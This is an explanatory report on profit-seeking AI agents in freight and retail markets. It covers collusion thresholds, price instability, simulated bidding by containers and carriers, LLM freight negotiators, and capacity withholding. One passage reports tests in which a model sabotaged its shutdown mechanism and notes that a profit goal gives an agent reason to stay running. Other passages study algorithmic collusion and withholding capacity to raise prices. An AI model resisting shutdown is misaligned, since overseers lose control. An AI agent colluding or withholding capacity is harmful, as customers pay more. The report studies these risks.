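# Self-interested AI agents in logistics and retail markets: how they behave, and the risks of collusion and instability

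## What these agents are, and how collusion and instability are defined

An autonomous economic agent is software that trades on a market to meet its own profit goal, within limits set by its owner or, in some proposals, with no limits. In logistics and retail, such an agent may run a truck, a container, a warehouse, a charging point or a shop. It decides which work to take and what to charge without a person approving each decision. Freight brokers already use AI agents for part of their work, and online shops have let software set prices for years. Research on these markets focuses mainly on two risks. Pricing agents may keep prices above the competitive level, and many agents reacting quickly to one another may make prices, orders or supply unstable. Most of the evidence comes from retail pricing and finance, with much less from logistics.

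A storage depot near a port could be run by software that posts a fee for each pallet space and changes the fee as the building fills. The software pays for electricity out of the receipts, orders a repair when a loading door jams, and keeps the surplus, either for an owner or in an account for the depot's upkeep. It can also turn customers away. Such a depot is a logistics node, meaning one unit of a transport or supply network that can accept, refuse or price work. The software could be as simple as a few dozen fixed rules, or it could be an LLM agent, whose decisions come from a large language model following written instructions.

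### From software agents to machines that own themselves

The idea is older than today's language models. Kephart (2002), in *Software agents and the route to the information economy*, expected many software agents to work as miniature businesses, buying information from other agents, refining it and selling the result. Internet trends of the time suggested that agents would come to charge one another for information, and software bidders had done better than human ones in laboratory experiments. Kephart reasoned that if agents were that competent, firms would use them widely, and agents would then spend much of their time dealing with other agents. Kephart left open how markets would behave at that point, though simulations had already produced cycles of price war.

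In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) also consider agents that trade physical work. In one scenario, a robot pays a second robot for the time and energy needed to do a nearby task, while a third agent, which has no body, sells the second robot information on whether the offered price is fair. They call a set of linked markets of this kind a "sandbox economy" and classify such economies by origin (designed or emergent) and by permeability, meaning how far events inside the sandbox can affect the human economy and vice versa. They expect that, without a change of course, the agent economy will emerge by accident and be highly permeable.

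The phrase "its own profit goal" may not be literally true of an AI agent. Hadfield and Koh (2025) argue in *An Economy of AI Agents* that a designer cannot write down a complete goal for an AI system, just as an employer cannot write a complete contract. Developers do build AI systems to optimise something, and economists model sellers as optimisers, but on Hadfield and Koh's account nobody can be sure what an agent is optimising, even if it is optimising. Sources also disagree about whether agents try to preserve themselves. Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, holds that machines have no drive of their own to survive and that someone must specify their goals from outside. Hadfield and Koh point to tests in which OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down, though those tests did not involve a market and tell us little about a pricing agent. Even without a separate survival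 drive, a profit goal gives the depot a reason to stay on, because it earns nothing when switched off.

Most economists who write about AI agents assume the agents have an owner. *The Coasean Singularity*, by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, defines them as systems that act on behalf of human principals. Under that definition, the depot's surplus always belongs to somebody. The more radical proposal is an agent with no owner. The Berlin art project terra0 gave an early and very pure example in *Can an augmented forest own and utilise itself?* (2016), which describes software that sells licences to log a forest's trees, saves the proceeds, buys the forest from its owners on the forest's behalf and then buys more land.

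In practice, the artists came to rely more on people. The Elysian's *A self governing forest by terra0* recounts how they came to think that a real forest needs a group of humans who stay interested and contribute money and time. Their later project consists of two plots near Beelitz in Germany. According to NEORT's *Autonomous Forest*, these have the legal form of an ordinary German association (a *Verein*), and a blockchain-based organisation handles governance. A black gum tree in Pittsburgh comes closer to the original idea. The Carnegie Museum of Art describes it as the de facto owner (in practice, though not necessarily in law) of a non-profit organisation, on land that a community college donated.

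Engineers have proposed commercial versions. *Trustworthy Decentralized Autonomous Machines* (Castillo, Castillo and colleagues, 2025) describes a vehicle with a digital wallet that collects fares, pays for its fuel and maintenance, and decides where to offer rides. The vehicle still manages resources for owners or stakeholders, so it is better described as self-running than self-owning.

Parts of the sketch now exist. Choo, reporting for DigitalToday, describes a test that the payments company Circle announced on 17 February 2026 with the robotics firm OpenMind, in which a robot named Bits paid a charging station in USDC, a digital token tied to the dollar, and charged itself without human involvement. Circle (2026) also offers wallets from which AI agents can pay for services, and Stripe's *Machine payments* describes a similar service for businesses that want to accept such payments. These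 services are available, but Bloomberg's *Stablecoin Firms Bet Big on AI Agent Payments That Barely Exist* (2026) indicates that they are still little used.

The larger gap is legal. Xu argues that today's agents have no legal identity, cannot own assets or enter binding agreements, and always depend on a person who holds the bank account or the cryptographic keys. The new wallets weaken the claim about holding money, but they do not give the software legal standing, so a machine that can pay its own electricity bill still does not own itself. Ownership may matter less for how prices behave, though, because a depot faces the same calculation when it sets a fee whether it keeps its surplus or passes it to a shareholder.

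### What a node earns

That arithmetic fits on one line. Per period,

profit = uptime × utilisation × capacity × (price − variable cost) − fixed cost

Uptime is the share of time the node is available for work, and utilisation is the share of its available capacity that customers buy. Variable cost is what the node spends to do one more unit of work. Fixed costs, such as rent, insurance and loan payments, are due even if the node has no customers.

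Suppose the depot has 1,000 pallet spaces to let each week, an uptime of 95% and a utilisation of 80%. It lets 760 spaces. At a price of €10 and a variable cost of €4 it earns €4,560 above variable cost, and after fixed costs of €1,500 it keeps €3,060. (These are invented figures, as are the others in the depot example.)

Higher uptime usually means higher profit. If better maintenance lifts uptime from 95% to 99%, the depot lets 32 more spaces a week and earns another €192. But if that maintenance costs €300 a week, it raises uptime and lowers profit. The two goals also conflict when the market price falls below €4. A profit-seeking depot then closes for the week, since every pallet it accepts adds to its loss, whereas software instructed to maximise uptime would stay open. A node may also sometimes earn more by being unavailable, if its absence raises the price of the remaining capacity.

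Fixed costs create a subtler conflict. In a slack week utilisation drops to 20%, the depot lets 190 spaces at €10, and it loses €360. A customer then offers €4.50 a space for 400 of the empty ones. Each space would bring in 50 cents more than the €4 it adds in costs, so accepting the offer cuts the loss to €160. By the same reasoning, the depot should accept any price above €4 for space that would otherwise stand empty. But even a full depot needs about €5.58 a space to cover its fixed costs as well. If every depot in the area follows this rule, the price can settle between €4 and €5.58, and all of them will slowly go broke even though each makes the right choice every week.

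### Competitive price, monopoly price and profit gain

The usual benchmark for judging whether a price is too high is the competitive price (the Bertrand-Nash price), at which no seller can gain by changing its own price in a single round. Suppose two depots offer the same storage at a variable cost of €4, and each has room for every customer in the district. If both charge €10, either can charge €9.99 and take all the business. The other can answer with €9.98, and both have reason to keep undercutting until the price reaches €4. In *Agentic markets*, Bichler (2026) recalls Bertrand's old result that, with identical goods and fully informed buyers, two sellers are enough to drive the price down to the cost of one more unit.

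The monopoly price is the one that maximises the sellers' joint profit. Suppose customers in the district want 1,600 spaces a week if storage is free, and 100 fewer for each euro added to the price. At €10 they take 600 spaces, and the two depots together earn 600 × €6 = €3,600 above variable cost, the most they can earn at any price. Any price above the competitive one, here €4, is supracompetitive.

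Since markets differ in costs and demand, researchers compare them by the profit gain, which places average profit on a scale from the competitive level (0) to the monopoly level (1):

profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

At €7 the two depots rent out 900 spaces and together earn €2,700. The profit gain is therefore 0.75, although the price is only halfway from €4 to €10. A profit gain is thus not a percentage overcharge, though it is easy to misread as one.

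The benchmark is awkward to apply to nodes with high fixed costs. At the competitive price of €4, both depots lose €1,500 a week and would eventually close. Real competitive prices are often higher, because sellers run out of capacity or because their services differ (one depot is nearer the motorway). In such a market, a study that uses variable cost as its benchmark will count prices as overcharging even when they only cover fixed costs such as rent.

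### When collusion can hold

Collusion can be explicit or tacit. In explicit collusion, sellers communicate to agree on prices or market shares, as two depots would if their software exchanged messages about keeping the fee at €10. In tacit collusion, sellers send no such messages, but each keeps its price up because it expects the other to retaliate if it cuts. In *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003) concede that "tacit coordination" might be the better term from a legal perspective, since tacit collusion need not involve collusion in the legal sense. Algorithmic collusion refers to supracompetitive outcomes that learning algorithms reach without being designed to.

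Why would a seller not simply undercut? Ivaldi and colleagues answer with a comparison of two income streams. Let *n* identical sellers of the same good charge the monopoly price and share the monopoly profit π equally. Let δ be the discount factor, the weight that a seller gives to next period's profit relative to this period's, between 0 and 1. A seller that keeps to the high price earns

π/n + δπ/n + δ²π/n + … = (π/n) ÷ (1 − δ)

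A seller that shaves its price takes the whole market once and earns π. From the next period on, everyone charges the competitive price and profit is zero for good. Keeping to the high price is at least as profitable if (π/n) ÷ (1 − δ) ≥ π. Dividing by π and rearranging gives

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

For two sellers the threshold is 0.5. Each depot earns €1,800 a week from the high price, and at δ = 0.5 those earnings are worth €3,600 today, the same as a price cut would bring in at once. With five sellers the threshold rises to 0.8, because each share falls to €720 a week while undercutting still brings in €3,600. More sellers make collusion harder because each gains more by undercutting and gives up less future profit.

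The formula allows collusion among many more sellers when prices can change often. At an interest rate of 10% a year, sellers that can change prices only once a year have a discount factor δ of about 0.91, which would support collusion among at most 11 of them. If they reprice daily, δ per period rises above 0.9997 and the same formula allows more than 3,800. The condition shows only when a high price can last once sellers have reached it. Ivaldi and colleagues state that theory does not predict whether sellers will reach a high price, or which one. The calculation suggests that impatience is unlikely to be the main obstacle to collusion for software that reprices every day or every minute.

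The obstacles are more likely to lie in the assumptions. The derivation assumes identical goods and costs, equal shares, steady demand, no new entrants, no known last period, prices that rivals can see, and enough capacity for one seller to serve everybody. The threat must also be credible, meaning that it must be in the sellers' interest to carry out the price war after a cut. This is not obvious for nodes with fixed costs, because a long war may close some of them and leave a survivor with the market to itself. Ivaldi and colleagues work out how the two-seller threshold of 0.5 changes when one assumption fails, and the examples in the last column apply their formulas.

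| Change to the two-seller case | Discount factor needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The smaller seller has only a share *s* of the market | 1 − s | 20% share: 0.80 |
| In each later period an entrant destroys the profit with probability μ | 1 ÷ (2 − μ) | μ = 50%: 0.67 |
| Prices stay fixed for *T* periods | (1/2)^(1/T) | T = 7: 0.91 |
| Demand changes by a rate *g* each period | 1 ÷ (2(1 + g)) | shrinking 20%: 0.63 |
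| Demand is randomly high or low, by a fraction ε | (1 + ε) ÷ (2 + ε) | ε = 50%: 0.60 |
| Sellers cannot see rivals' prices, and demand vanishes with probability μ | 1 ÷ (2(1 − μ)) | μ = 20%: 0.63 |

Freight demand is seasonal, and Ivaldi and colleagues find that predictable swings in demand hinder collusion even more than random ones. A firm gains most from cutting its price at the peak, and its rivals' punishment comes in the lean months that follow, when it has less to lose. Many freight prices are also set in private contracts that rivals never see, whereas online shops post theirs publicly. This is one reason to be cautious about applying results from retail to freight.

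A high price alone does not prove tacit or explicit collusion, because search costs can also produce one. Bichler describes a result of Diamond's that applies to the two depots. Both charge €4, and checking the other depot's fee takes a customer ten cents' worth of effort. If one depot raises its fee to €4.05, its customers stay, because checking the other would take more effort than the saving is worth. The other depot then does the same, and the increases continue until both charge the monopoly price of €10. Bichler doubts that software shoppers will prevent this, even though they can check a thousand fees with almost no effort, because current AI agents often look at few options or favour the ones listed first, which has much the same effect as a search cost.

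Hadfield and Koh cite work suggesting that some learning algorithms also settle at a high price without any threat, because they discard low prices after too little experimentation. Buyers pay too much either way, but the remedy may differ.

Better evidence of tacit collusion comes from how rivals respond to a price cut. If they lower their prices for a time and then return to high ones, sellers are following a reward-punishment scheme. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) found this pattern among learning algorithms in a simulated market. Researchers can force a price cut in an experiment and observe the response, but in a real market they have to find one that happened for other reasons.

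### Instability

Instability here means price movements that the agents create or enlarge by reacting to one another, and that costs and demand cannot explain. Price changes caused by higher fuel costs or a frozen harbour do not count. Instability appears in three observable patterns.

One is the Edgeworth cycle, in which sellers undercut each other step by step until one jumps back to a high price and the rest follow. The two depots might go from €10 to €9.90 and on down towards €4, where another cut would gain so little that one of them does better by returning to €10 and waiting. Cycles can look like healthy competition, and partly are, but the price level alone neither proves collusion nor rules it out. In a model that Ivaldi and colleagues discuss, sellers who cannot see each other's prices mistake a week of poor sales for cheating and start a price war. The war helps sustain the collusion,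 and after a limited time the sellers return to the monopoly price.

Another pattern is runaway prices or orders, which keep moving in one direction or swing more and more widely because each agent reacts to another agent's last move. A pricing rule that always adds a margin to a rival's price will cause this unless the rival's rule pulls the price back down by at least as much. In supply chains, the related problem is the bullwhip effect, in which order swings grow as orders pass from shop to wholesaler to factory. One can measure it by comparing how much orders vary at each stage with how much retail sales vary.

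The remaining pattern is a sudden loss of supply or of liquidity (how easily traders can buy or sell without moving the price much). The "flash crash" of May 2010 was a sudden and severe collapse in American financial markets that researchers attribute to interacting trading algorithms. Tomašev and colleagues treat it as a warning for agent economies in general, and fear that a similar crash in a permeable one would spill over into the real economy. A similar collapse could happen in logistics without a financial market. Suppose a hundred depots all follow the same sensible rule of closing whenever the cost of power pushes variable cost above the going price. On an evening when power is expensive, they all close within the same few minutes, and the trucks already on the road have nowhere to unload.

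## A freight market where containers and carriers bid for themselves

The idea that a container could buy its own passage grew out of the Physical Internet, a plan to reorganise freight on the model of the digital internet. The logistics researcher Benoit Montreuil introduced the plan in 2010. As *Advancing the Physical Internet with GraphRAG* (2026) summarises it, goods travel in modular containers through transit hubs, where containers from different places can share a truck.

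American long-haul carriers often have long-term contracts at a fixed rate per mile, and their drivers can be away for weeks, according to Shaikh, Montreuil and colleagues (2021) in *Introducing Services and Protocols for Inter-Hub Transportation in the Physical Internet*. In the Physical Internet, a container would instead change trucks at the hubs, as in a relay race. Each hub would follow shared rules and decide the container's next step locally, without a central planner fixing its path.

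In the version that Shaikh and colleagues simulate, a hub orders trucks on terms agreed in advance, without any bidding. The hub works out how long each container can wait without missing its delivery date. When the remaining time gets close to the time a truck needs to arrive, the hub orders a truck, loads the urgent containers and fills the rest of the truck with others going the same way.

*Smart Containers With Bidding Capacity* (Van Heeswijk, 2020) goes a step further and simulates a market in which the containers bid. It notes that a recent review of the field mentioned no paper with the container as the main actor. In the simulation, each container bids every day, on its shipper's behalf, for space on a single transport service. Waiting costs money, and missing the due date costs more. Each container exists for only a few days, so it has little chance to learn by itself what bid is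 high enough. The containers therefore pool their bids and results to learn one bidding policy, although they compete for the same space.

Van Heeswijk found that this pooling was enough to produce stable bids, and that further information about the system helped only slightly. Carriers, however, may gain by withholding information from the containers. The pooling solves an engineering problem, but if rival carriers pooled their asking prices for the same reason, they could easily use the pool to collude explicitly.

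### One shipper, one carrier and a broker

In the 2020 model, the carrier follows a fixed rule. *Strategic bidding in freight transport using deep reinforcement learning* (Van Heeswijk, 2021) lets the carrier learn too. This is early work, and the agents are small neural networks that only output prices.

Every day a truck with a fixed capacity leaves a hub. The shipper names a bid for each waiting container, and the carrier, which cannot see the bids, names an ask for each. A broker then picks the containers that will travel. For those containers the shipper pays its bid, the carrier receives its ask and the broker keeps the difference, the bid-ask spread. The rest can try again the next day until their due date. For each container that travels, the rewards are

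shipper's reward = willingness to pay − bid

carrier's reward = ask − transport cost

broker's reward = bid − ask

and all three are zero for a container that stays behind. The broker chooses whichever set of containers has the largest total spread and still fits in the truck. Suppose four units of room are left, and the broker can take either one container of volume 4 with a spread of 5 or two containers of volume 2 with a spread of 3 each. It takes the two smaller ones and earns 6.

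For example, a container of volume 2 might have to travel a distance of 3. In the model, the shipper will pay at most 2 per unit of volume per unit of distance, and the carrier's cost is 1, so the shipper will pay up to 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 for a trip that costs the carrier 1 × 2 × 3 = 6. If the shipper bids 10 and the carrier asks 8, the shipper gains 12 − 10 = 2, the carrier gains 8 − 6 = 2 and the broker gains 10 − 8 = 2.

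That even split is unlikely to last. The shipper could have bid 8.01 and still had its container moved, and the carrier could have asked 9.99. Both have reason to close the gap until bid and ask meet. If they meet at 9, say, neither gains by changing its price alone. A lower bid or a higher ask leaves the container in the hub, while a higher bid or a lower ask only gives money to the broker. The same is true at every price from 6 to 12, provided the broker still moves containers on which it earns nothing, so there are infinitely many equilibria. In theory, the broker ends up with nothing, but theory doesn't determine how the shipper and the carrier divide the surplus of 6, which depends on how the two programs learn.

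Van Heeswijk scores each run by its adherence to equilibrium, the share of the surplus that the shipper and the carrier keep between them. The container above scores (2 + 2) ÷ 6, or 67%, and a container that never travels scores zero. High adherence doesn't show that prices are competitive, because the score doesn't depend on how the shipper and the carrier split the surplus. A container shipped at a price of 6 scores 100%, and so does one shipped at 12, where the carrier takes the whole surplus. If several carriers with spare trucks served the route, they would undercut each other until the price fell to 6, as in the two-depot example, while a successful cartel would charge 12.

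### How the programs learn, and how well

Each agent draws its prices from a bell curve. After a batch of simulated days, it shifts the curve towards the prices that brought higher rewards. An agent sees only whether a price succeeded, and a container left behind earns zero whatever the bid was, so the agent can't tell from a failure which way to shift the curve. Van Heeswijk therefore adds a penalty equal to the profit the agent would have made at its rejected price. A shipper that bids 7 for a container worth 12 and fails loses 5 points, but if it bids 11 and fails, it loses only 1. Because the lowest failed bids bring the largest penalties, the shipper learns to raise them. The carrier gets a similar penalty for asking too much, but only if the truck had spare room.

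In the simpler of two settings, one container arrives each day and must leave the same day. The cost is 1 and the willingness to pay is 2. About 99% of containers travelled, and adherence reached about 95%, with most runs between 90% and 95%.

The harder setting has up to ten new containers a day, in 125 varieties, and containers can wait for several days. In the first runs, three of the six combinations of learning style and truck size never settled, and the other three averaged between 53% and 65% adherence. The 85% in the paper's abstract comes from later runs, in which both agents learned slowly and started with prices halfway between cost and willingness to pay. With the smaller truck, the new starting prices raised the shipper's share of the surplus from 5% to 54% and cut the carrier's from 74% to 39%. Van Heeswijk concedes that this fix is not necessarily rational for each agent, and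 a carrier out for its own profit would have no reason to adopt it.

### Who gets the surplus

In further runs of the simple setting, van Heeswijk kept the carrier's program fixed and changed the shipper's program one thing at a time. The table gives average shares of the surplus, and the broker takes the rest.

| Change to the shipper's program | Shipper | Carrier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.43 |
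| No penalty for containers left behind | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| Penalty five times as heavy | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| First bids around 1 (the carrier's cost) instead of 2 | 0.66 | 0.29 |
| Learning ten times slower | 0.33 | 0.51 |

Costs and demand are the same in every row of the table. A shipper whose program has no penalty for failure gets three times as much as the carrier, while one whose program has a heavy penalty gets less than half as much. A shipper that opened with a low bid still had 62% of the surplus at the end of the run, long after the carrier had had time to adjust. An owner who saw this table would switch off the penalty and start with a low bid.

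But the other owner can read it too. When both owners' agents opened boldly, learned fast and faced little penalty for failure, no containers travelled. Each agent stuck to its opening price and never found one the other would accept. In the harder setting, the result was much the same when both opened boldly, even with slow learning and the penalty. There was no trade with the smaller truck, and only 13% of the possible volume with the larger one. This is a form of instability, though trade failed from the start rather than collapsing later.

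If one agent is bold, the other does best by giving way. In the two combinations where neither side could gain by changing its opening, the shipper was bold. It took about 90% of the surplus, and the carrier got 1% or 2%. Like the depots that accept any price above variable cost, such a carrier has almost nothing left to cover its fixed costs.

The choice of learning algorithm could also make the market fail. In an actor-critic program, a second network (the critic) estimates what a price will earn, and the pricing network learns at least partly from those estimates. With one variant, trade died out. With another, nearly every container travelled but adherence was zero, which means the broker took the whole surplus. This happens when both agents stay at their opening prices, 2 for the shipper and 1 for the carrier. Checking only how full the trucks were would not have revealed the problem.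 Van Heeswijk attributes these failures to the agents' changing strategies, which soon make the critic's estimates out of date.

None of this can show collusion among carriers, because there is only one. A price near 12 would mean that the carrier had out-bargained the shipper. Tacit collusion also normally requires agents to react to each other's past prices, which these programs cannot do because their inputs describe the waiting containers but not past prices. Adding a second carrier with the same program would allow undercutting, but neither carrier could follow a strategy of punishing the other for it.

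### Nine carriers at once

A more recent simulation, *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026), does have rival carriers. De Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues wrote nine negotiating programs and ran all of them on both sides of an invented freight market. Every shipper bargains with every carrier at the same time, for up to twelve turns. A matching procedure then pairs shippers with carriers. Shippers prefer the cheapest carrier they have a deal with, and carriers prefer the shipper that pays most, so a carrier can agree on a price and still lose the load to a cheaper rival.

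The balanced market has nine shippers and nine carriers. In the other two conditions, either carriers or shippers are scarce because two of them drop out. The table shows the share of negotiations that ended in a load and the average margin in dollars for five of the nine carrier programs. The margin is the price minus the route's reference price, and a carrier without a load scores zero.

| Carrier's program | Balanced | Carriers scarce | Shippers scarce |
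|---|---|---|---|
| Learned by trial and error, without rivals | 62%, $90 | 84%, $142 | 16%, $41 |
| Learned by trial and error, against rivals | 92%, $29 | 93%, $36 | 92%, $36 |
| Imitates another program's offers | 79%, $99 | 84%, $112 | 62%, $65 |
| Calculates the offer with the best expected result | 79%, $80 | 87%, $79 | 76%, $75 |
| Fixed rules | 93%, −$46 | 93%, −$19 | 94%, −$62 |

The program in the first row learned against one opponent at a time, much as van Heeswijk's agents did. It earned more than any other carrier when carriers were scarce. When shippers were scarce, it found a load in only 16% of negotiations, because its training had not prepared it to lose an agreed deal to a cheaper rival. This makes it doubtful that bold bidding, which did well in the one-carrier model because the shipper had nowhere else to go, would still be profitable if carriers competed.

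Although it found a load in only 16% of negotiations, its profit still averaged $41, roughly the same as that of the program that had learned against rivals and found a load 92% of the time. The carrier with fixed rules was the busiest of all but averaged $62 below the reference price. High utilisation is evidently a poor indicator of whether a node is making money.

De Avila-Armenta and colleagues caution that the steady match rate of the program trained against rivals does not prove that such training fixes the problem in the first row. The fixed-rule program kept its loads just as reliably without any training. The program that learned against rivals also had a defect. During training it had only one negotiation open at a time, so it never learned to use one negotiation as leverage in another. When it played the shipper, it opened at about 94% of the most it was allowed to pay, and the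 first carrier it met accepted at once.

Dividing the study's total margins by the number of loads gives roughly $80 a load when carriers were scarce, $59 in the balanced market and $44 when shippers were scarce. Prices moved with scarcity, as they should in a competitive market. But the experiment could hardly have produced collusion, because no carrier could see a rival's negotiations and the programs did not learn during the tournament, so they could not discover that price cuts would provoke retaliation. The prices are also synthetic, and all four authors work for Freight Technologies, a company that develops automated freight brokering.

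De Avila-Armenta and colleagues also tried nine language models in a smaller version of the market. The models lost to the two strongest conventional programs in 32 of 36 comparisons and won none. They were open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, well behind the leading systems of 2026. One of the largest failed mainly because it ran too slowly on the workstation. The result is therefore weak evidence about what a current frontier model would do as a carrier.

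Real freight data might settle more questions, but they are hard to get. *Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Bidding in Truckload Markets* (2018) observed that prices and refusals on the spot market, where shippers and carriers agree on single loads at short notice, stay largely private between the parties. This secrecy also hinders tacit collusion.

### Agents that already bargain for their owners

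Companies have begun to hand some bargaining to software, mostly on the buying side. Walmart uses language-model agents from the firm Pactum for small contracts with thousands of suppliers, according to *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), which relies on Pactum's own website for this claim. The vendors Arkestro, Globality and Fairmarkit manage purchasing negotiations for Boeing, BP and other large buyers. These agents handle purchasing in general, and it is unclear how much of that is freight. The paper also recommends an automatic profitability check on deals for agents built on weaker models.

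A design for freight brokers shows what an owner's price limits can look like. The broker in this case is a party to the bargaining: it buys transport from carriers as cheaply as it can. Nguyen, Wang and Bras (2026), in *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation*, give the agent a floor, a target and a ceiling for each load, all from the brokerage's own pricing model. A formula then sets every offer:

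offer in round *t* = floor + (*t*/*T*)^(1/β) × (target − floor)

Here *T* is the number of rounds, and β is 3 divided by the gap between target and floor, with the gap measured as a percentage of the floor. The agent therefore concedes faster when it has less to gain by holding out. With a floor of $2,000 and a target of $2,020, the gap is 1% and β is 3, so halfway through ten rounds the agent offers about $2,016, having conceded 79% of the gap. With a target of $2,120, the gap is 6% and β is 0.5, so at the same point the agent offers $2,030, having conceded 25%.

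If fuel prices or other news lower the target during the talks, the agent holds its last offer, since carriers would see withdrawing it as bad faith. This happened in 3.2% of the simulated negotiations, and only 30% of those ended in a deal, compared with 65% overall.

If the agent uses a language model, the model only puts the formula's numbers into words. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a carrier therefore cannot get a better price from the agent by hiding instructions in a message. For comparison, they let a 20-billion-parameter language model set prices itself, with the ceiling written into its prompt. It closed 70% of deals, compared with 64% for the formula, a difference that could be due to chance. It saved its owner somewhat less on each deal, and it went back on its offers an average of 2.6 times per negotiation, which the formula never did.

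Because the formula is predictable, simulated carriers that stalled until the last rounds got a higher rate than cooperative carriers, and both groups always got a deal. The broker kept 66% of the distance between the ceiling and the floor when carriers stalled and 81% when they cooperated. These results all come from simulations with invented loads, and two of the three authors work for the logistics company Transportation Insight / NTG.

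Carriers in digital freight marketplaces have a simpler decision, because the marketplace posts a price for each load and they either accept or refuse it. *Coordinating Spot and Contract Supply in Freight Marketplaces* (2026) notes that a marketplace can change the price as carriers come and go, and that carriers may cancel a booked load and book it again to get a better rate. Its model assumes that the chance of finding a carrier for one load doesn't depend on the chance for another, which is reasonable if the market is large and carriers have different preferences. The assumption would be less reasonable if many carriers used the same agent and refused the same loads together. They might do this by accident, or to push the price up, as some drivers and power plants have done by holding back capacity.

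Agents can already run such a market, at least in a demonstration. In an example from *Fetch.ai* (2025), a paper on that company's agent platform, a logistics agent announces a delivery and courier agents work out their bids, with no person taking part in the auction. Each courier agent signs its bid cryptographically, and the logistics agent checks the signature. The check proves who sent the bid and that nobody altered it on the way, but it cannot show whether two couriers worked out their bids separately.

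## Drivers and power plants that hold back capacity

Carriers that refuse loads together can push up the price without any of them asking for more. Suppose ten trucks serve one route, each can carry one load a day at a variable cost of 40, and the price of a load depends on how many trucks are online:

price = 200 − 10 × trucks online

With all ten trucks online, the price is 100 and each truck earns 60, for a total of 600. If two stay in the yard, the price rises to 120 and the other eight earn 80 each, for a total of 640. This capacity withholding cuts the fleet's uptime in the profit formula to 80%, but the higher price more than makes up for it. Idling a third truck would lower the total to 630.

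Customers lose much more than the carriers gain. Those who still ship pay 160 more in total. Two loads worth 110 and 100 to their owners go unshipped, though a truck could have carried either for 40.

An owner's incentive to idle a truck depends on how many trucks it owns. Suppose an owner has *m* trucks and its rivals all stay online. The owner earns 60*m* with every truck working. If it idles one, the price is 110 and it earns 70(*m* − 1), which is more than 60*m* only if *m* is at least eight. An owner of seven earns 420 either way. An owner of one truck would give up 60 and make each of nine rivals 10 richer. The owner of eight can profit from idling a truck without coordinating with anyone, so this is market power but not collusion.

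The threshold drops if the trucks differ. Suppose one truck is old and costs 95 a load to run. Its owner gives up only 5 by idling it and gains 10 on each of their other trucks, so an owner of two trucks would profit. *Market Power Abuse in Wholesale Electricity Markets* measures the cost of withholding power the same way, as the market price minus the cost of producing the unit. A small fleet with one inefficient truck can therefore have a stronger motive to withhold than a larger fleet of efficient trucks.

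Ten owners with one good truck each could take turns staying home. If each took one day in five off, each would average 64 a day instead of 60. But a driver who worked on a day off would earn 70 that day instead of nothing, so the arrangement needs enforcement.

Independent drivers can also gain if the price stays high after they return. An app might set the price by the formula above but update it only every few minutes. A driver could then log off, wait for the price to rise, and take a load at the higher price before the next update, losing only a few minutes of work instead of a day.

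### Ride-hailing drivers who log off together

Some drivers for ride-hailing apps have done this. They were people responding to a pricing algorithm, so the evidence concerns the incentive and not the behaviour of AI agents. Schröder, Storch and colleagues (2020), in *Anomalous supply shortages from dynamic pricing in on-demand mobility*, model it as a game between two drivers who share an average of one to two customers. When customers outnumber the drivers online, the app adds a surge fee:

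surge = maximum surge × (customers − drivers online) ÷ customers

If only one driver logs off, the other is sure of a customer at the raised fare, and the first comes back to whatever demand is left. If both log off, both come back to the full surge and share the customers equally. The table shows one driver's average earnings under these rules, using made-up values of $10 for the base fare and $5 for the maximum surge, and assuming customers accept any fare.

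| Average customers | Both stay on | Stays on, other logs off | Logs off, other stays on | Both log off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | $6.00 | $10.83 | $2.17 | $9.00 |
| 1.6 | $8.00 | $11.88 | $7.13 | $12.00 |
| 1.8 | $9.00 | $12.22 | $9.78 | $13.50 |

With 1.2 customers, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Both drivers would be better off if both logged off, but each earns more by staying on, whatever the other does. With 1.6 customers, logging off is worthwhile only for a driver who trusts the other to do the same. With 1.8, logging off is better whatever the other driver does, so the drivers need no agreement. If customers leave when fares rise, a driver who logs off is more likely to miss out, so logging off is worthwhile in a narrower range of conditions.

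Schröder and colleagues also simulated 160 drivers at one location. Short price surges appeared outside rush hour even though demand was constant. But the researchers programmed the drivers to maximise their collective profit, so the simulation cannot show how separate drivers would come to cooperate.

To study real markets, the researchers collected about 28 million Uber price estimates on 137 routes in 59 urban areas between 31 May and 25 June 2019. They separated slow price changes, which follow traffic, from fast ones, which come from the surge fee. At Reagan National Airport in Washington, where local television had reported that drivers were causing shortages on purpose, the fare jumped repeatedly in the evening, with no apparent correlation with the number of seats on arriving planes. Six other locations, in Warsaw, Montreal, Chicago, New York and Chennai, had similar patterns.

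Schröder and colleagues consider it likely that drivers at those six locations logged off on purpose, but they acknowledge that the data cannot prove it. The number of drivers online is not public, arriving seats are only a rough measure of demand, and an algorithm that overreacts to small changes might produce similar jumps by itself. The evidence for Washington is stronger because the price data match the news reports.

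Repeated log-offs can make prices unstable as well as high. *Price Cycles in Ridesharing Platforms* (2022) describes how the fare falls after drivers return, until it is low enough for them to log off again. The pattern resembles an Edgeworth cycle, except that the app lowers the price rather than drivers undercutting each other. According to Wang and Fielbaum's summary of the paper in *When Disclosure Is Compulsory* (2026), this behaviour can be an equilibrium, and a price floor removes the cycles.

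Wang and Fielbaum simulated 500 drivers in Manhattan, each run by a language model and told to maximise its own net income. Under one of the platform's two dispatch policies, the fleet refused only about 50 passengers a day when the drivers did not know the platform's rules, and almost none once they did. This is weak evidence that AI drivers would not withhold capacity, because the simulation gave them no way to go offline. The drivers also had no memory beyond what each prompt contained, which would make it hard to learn a strategy that takes several steps.

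### Power plants with convenient faults

The best-documented cases of withheld capacity come from electricity markets, where people again make the decisions. Many power markets pay every supplier the highest accepted price, so one idle plant can raise the income of all the others. Bergler, Heim and Hüschelrath (2017), in *Strategic capacity withholding through failures in the German-Austrian electricity market*, note that when demand is high, even a small cut in supply can raise the price substantially.

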